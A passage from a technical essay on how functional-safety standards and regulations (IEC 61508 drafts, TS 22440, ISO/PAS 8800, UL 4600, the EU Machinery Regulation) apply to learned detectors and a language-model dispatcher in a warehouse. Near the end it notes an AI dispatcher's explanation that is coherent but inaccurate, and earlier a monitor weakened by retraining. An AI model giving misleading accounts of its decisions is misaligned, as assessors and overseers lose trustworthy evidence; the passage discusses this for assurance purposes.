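The dispatcher's level is less clear, and both of ISO/IEC's worked examples use image networks, not language models. If the dispatcher could call `reset_truck`, it would decide whether a stopped truck stays still. That is a safety function, so the dispatcher would be at Level A1.

Level C looks right for the dispatcher if it lacks that tool and the laser guard is in place. ISO/IEC's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which the dispatcher does whenever it sends a truck towards somebody. A language model that reads free text and has a command line looks like Class III, for which ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods at Level C. With fixed input fields and a short list of permitted routes, the team could argue for Class II.

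The manufacturer might argue for Level D instead, because the guard is separate and is already designed for a bad dispatcher. But one reason to prefer Level C is that a new version of the dispatcher could make the guard less effective even if the guard itself doesn't change, as further training did to the monitor in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues. ISO/IEC presents the scheme as an example, so it can't be used to settle the choice, and the manufacturer should agree the level with its assessor early.

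The scheme is also awkward to apply to coding agents. If the language model that writes `check_distance` is Class III, it has no known route at Level B1. Yet the existing tool rules allow its use when engineers fully check its output. That seems the sounder approach, because engineers can read the code.

### What ISO/IEC says about trace links

Annex A of the report reviews the techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 one by one. Fourteen of them concern traceability, and ISO/IEC marks 13 of those as applicable to AI as well. The 14 include links from requirements to the architecture, the tests, the validation plan and later changes, but none mentions source code.

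This is limited encouragement, because the annex covers only Class I elements and so doesn't guarantee that the links work for a person detector. The one technique that ISO/IEC marks as difficult also comes near the top of the chain. It links the system's safety requirements to the software's, which ISO/IEC says can be hard to write for a model. For example, a requirement to detect every pedestrian on the road doesn't specify whether that includes a person in a wheelchair. If the software requirement is missing, the links below it have no starting point.

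ISO/IEC gives the reason in its discussion of testing. Choosing the training data replaces writing a specification, so no individual statement exists to which a developer could trace one aspect of behaviour. As a remedy, it ties the data to the hazard analysis through four questions. For the hazard of hitting somebody who is kneeling, the forklift team would ask:

1. Do the datasets include kneeling people at all?
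2. Do the test images cover the reasonable variations, such as people facing away or holding a box?
3. Are there enough images, and are they different enough from one another?
4. Does the detector give the same answer when the picture changes in ways that a person would ignore?

The first three could be columns in a trace table. The fourth needs tests of the trained model. So does any claim that the detector works, because ISO/IEC warns that even a well-designed dataset doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. For the warehouse truck, it also lists traceability documents that link the performance requirements in existing standards to the network's requirements. The links extend to those requirements and the test results, but not to the network's weights.

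### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 draft of Part 1 for the next edition of IEC 61508 uses the classes to define the standard's scope. The standard would apply to Class I, and to Class II only in combination with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft doesn't list Class III. Under a note in the draft, integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a chip could have a SIL 3 rating while running a model that the standard doesn't cover.

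The drafts aren't consistent. In the scope of Part 3, on software, IEC names all three classes without that condition. But that sentence is missing words and looks like an editing mistake, so it is weak evidence that IEC meant to admit Class III.

The final text should settle this, but IEC hasn't published it. In its summary of changes to Part 1, IEC mentions a clarification on artificial intelligence and software technology classes but doesn't repeat the draft's conditions. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the new edition as expected in early 2027. Until it is published, any claim that IEC 61508 accepts or excludes a class is based on a draft.

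#### TS 22440

IEC's functional-safety committee and ISO/IEC's AI committee are writing TS 22440 to supply the requirements that the 2024 report lacks. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, Part 1 will set requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool. Developers are to use it alongside the existing standards.

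ISO/IEC registered Part 1 of TS 22440 as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026. If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is ready, the developer of a Class II detector will have a standard that depends on an unfinished document.

The people involved in the ISO and IEC work don't seem to be planning a way around traceability. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message sent to a mailing list just before a meeting in Sydney. Kindermann wants AI developers to face questions about requirement management, configuration management and "solid proof of validity of the concept". The message is not a committee statement, but it suggests that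 the specification will call for AI developers to adopt safety engineers' habits, including the record-keeping.

Kindermann also wrote that anyone who defends using AI in a safety function today has to explain why they took the risk, but that people might one day have to explain why they didn't use it. The second point is somewhat persuasive for the forklift if a learned detector can make it stop for people whom a simple sensor misses.

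### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

Until the new edition appears, developers have to deal with an entry called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in the 2010 text's table of software architecture techniques. The standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

Some engineers read this guidance as applying to AI in general. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, summarises it as advice against using AI above SIL 1. The forklift's person detection corresponds roughly to SIL 2, so on this reading the standard advises against using a learned detector for it.

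A narrower reading fits the words better. The entry is about fault correction, and the entries near it in the table, such as retrying after a fault, graceful degradation and reconfiguring a system as it runs, are ways for a running system to cope when something goes wrong. A detector that finds people doesn't correct faults. ISO/IEC also wrote in 2024 that mature functional-safety standards don't currently address AI, apart from some that forbid it. That would be an odd description of IEC 61508 if the entry were a general rule.

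The two readings differ less in practice than the dispute suggests. A developer can still use a "not recommended" technique by giving reasons in the safety plan and agreeing them with the assessor. The narrow reading doesn't by itself permit the detector, which still has to satisfy the other techniques, including traceability. ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that the entry was under review, but IEC doesn't mention it in the summary of changes to Part 3, so the outcome of the review is unknown.

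### ISO/PAS 8800 and road vehicles

In 2024, ISO published a more specific document for carmakers, PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers AI systems that are unsafe because they malfunction or because they perform too poorly, whereas ISO 26262 was written for malfunctions. A detector that performs too poorly may miss a kneeling pedestrian even though its chip and code have no fault and each weight is exactly what training produced.

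PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 rather than replacing it. Its final draft has a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, with a mapping between the layers in the two documents. The processor and the program that runs the network can stay under ISO 26262, while PAS 8800 covers the model and its data.

On traceability, the scope sets out the items that a carmaker has to connect. The carmaker derives safety requirements for the function, considers the quality and completeness of the data, verifies the result and collects evidence for an argument that the whole system is safe. For a pedestrian detector, the chain could run like this:

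1. Safety goal: the car doesn't hit pedestrians.
2. Requirement on the model: a minimum detection rate for people who are crouching, in stated light and weather.
3. Requirement on the data: enough varied images of crouching people, labelled to a stated standard.
4. Evidence: test results for the released version.
5. Argument: why these results justify the safety goal.

The published scope doesn't specify what form the links should take. Data requirements can be very precise. In ISO/IEC's car example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each road image, pixel by pixel, and a third person marks a random 10% again. An auditor can check whether the labelling team did that, but tests are needed to check whether the network then learned where the lanes are.

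PAS 8800 may soon gain two new parts. In February, ISO (2026) listed proposals for one on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements.

### How UL 4600 differs

UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the carmaker choose the methods, whereas ISO 26262 gives the carmaker processes and methods to follow. UL 4600 contains long lists of topics, including machine learning, and the safety case must address each topic or give a reason for leaving it out. An independent assessor then looks for gaps and weak evidence.

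A missing trace link has different consequences under ISO 26262 and UL 4600. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker that can't link a requirement to its implementation has to justify a substitute for a method in the standard. Under UL 4600, the carmaker claims that the detector finds crouching pedestrians often enough and defends that claim with whatever evidence it has, including any trace links. It also has to define measurements that show whether its claims still hold once the cars are on the road.

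This suits learned components better, but it requires more judgment from the assessor. Two assessors will usually agree on whether a matrix has empty cells, but they may well disagree on whether 3,000 images of crouching people are enough. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for such questions, and a fluent argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A carmaker can use both approaches, since the evidence it gathers for PAS 8800 can go into a UL 4600 safety case.

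### Regulators of machinery and workplaces

For the forklift, the EU Machinery Regulation will have more direct force than any of these documents, because it is law. From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer can't certify its own product if a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must instead go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The rule covers both separate safety components and systems built into a machine.

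A detector that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly needs this assessment. It is less clear whether a detector with frozen weights does, because its behaviour evolved during training but no longer changes. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body about this before finishing the design. The requirement would not apply to the dispatcher if the laser guard performs the safety function.

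The regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine stay within its defined task and movement space. An earlier report on machine learning in machinery (ISO, 2021) similarly covers only applications designed to act within specific limits. A dispatcher that chooses from fixed routes fits that description much better than one with access to a command line. Neither restriction shows how a manufacturer should link a requirement to a trained model. The notified body will have to judge that, probably using whatever standards exist by then.

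The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, applies its existing rules to AI. It expects a risk assessment where AI affects health and safety, and controls that reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The warehouse's owner has the same duty for a conventional truck, and that duty doesn't depend on any particular form of trace link.

### Assessors and their certificates

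Iyenghar and EL-Sayed are both engineers at certification companies. Iyenghar gives advice on language models and EL-Sayed criticizes the tool rules, but neither commits a certifier to accepting or rejecting a learned safety function.

Certificates are firmer evidence, but buyers can easily misread them. A supplier might offer the forklift's manufacturer any of these:

| What the certificate covers | What it supports | What it leaves open |
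|---|---|---|
| A process | The supplier has sound procedures for requirements and data | Whether this detector finds kneeling people |
| A tool | The software that converts or checks a model does its job | Whether the model was any good to begin with |
| Hardware | The chip handles its own faults well enough for a given SIL | Everything about the model running on it |
| A learned function | One version of the detector meets its requirements in stated conditions | Later versions and other conditions |

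Only the last would answer the question about R1. ISO/IEC mentions one certified product, Nvidia's TensorRT, which converts a trained model into a form that runs efficiently in the finished system. It belongs in the tool row. If the detector misses kneeling people, it will still miss them after a perfect conversion. ISO/IEC contrasts TensorRT with TensorFlow, a common program for training models, and notes that certified tools are hard to find because developers typically use off-the-shelf software.

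The ISO/IEC report contains no example of a certificate for a learned safety function. Its warehouse truck example only illustrates classification. Assessors may have certified learned functions elsewhere, but they often share their detailed reports only with the manufacturer. A buyer who sees "SIL 2" beside the word "AI" should ask for the certificate's scope, the exact model version and the operating conditions.

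#### Reasoning traces and tool logs

None of these standards bodies appears to have said whether a reasoning trace or a tool log can replace a trace link. Neither is among the techniques ISO/IEC reviews in Annex A. That annex keeps IEC 61508's technique of recording and analysing data, but for module testing it applies the technique to managing training, validation and test data. The positions of the TÜV organisations, UL Solutions and the certification company exida are also not established.

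ISO/IEC comes closest to addressing this in its discussion of explanations. It warns that a system may explain its decisions clearly and coherently but inaccurately or incompletely, which describes the dispatcher's note about truck 7 well. It advises evaluators to consider whether an explanation is correct, complete and reproducible. An assessor who applied that advice to a reasoning trace would want to see the repeated trials with the picker and the late order as well as the text.

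ISO/IEC gives slightly more support to logs. It accepts that incident statistics can provide continuing evidence of safety once a system is approved and operating. It also notes that explanations can help investigators after an incident if someone has recorded the input data, which may otherwise be lost. A tool log that stores the dispatcher's full input would preserve that data.
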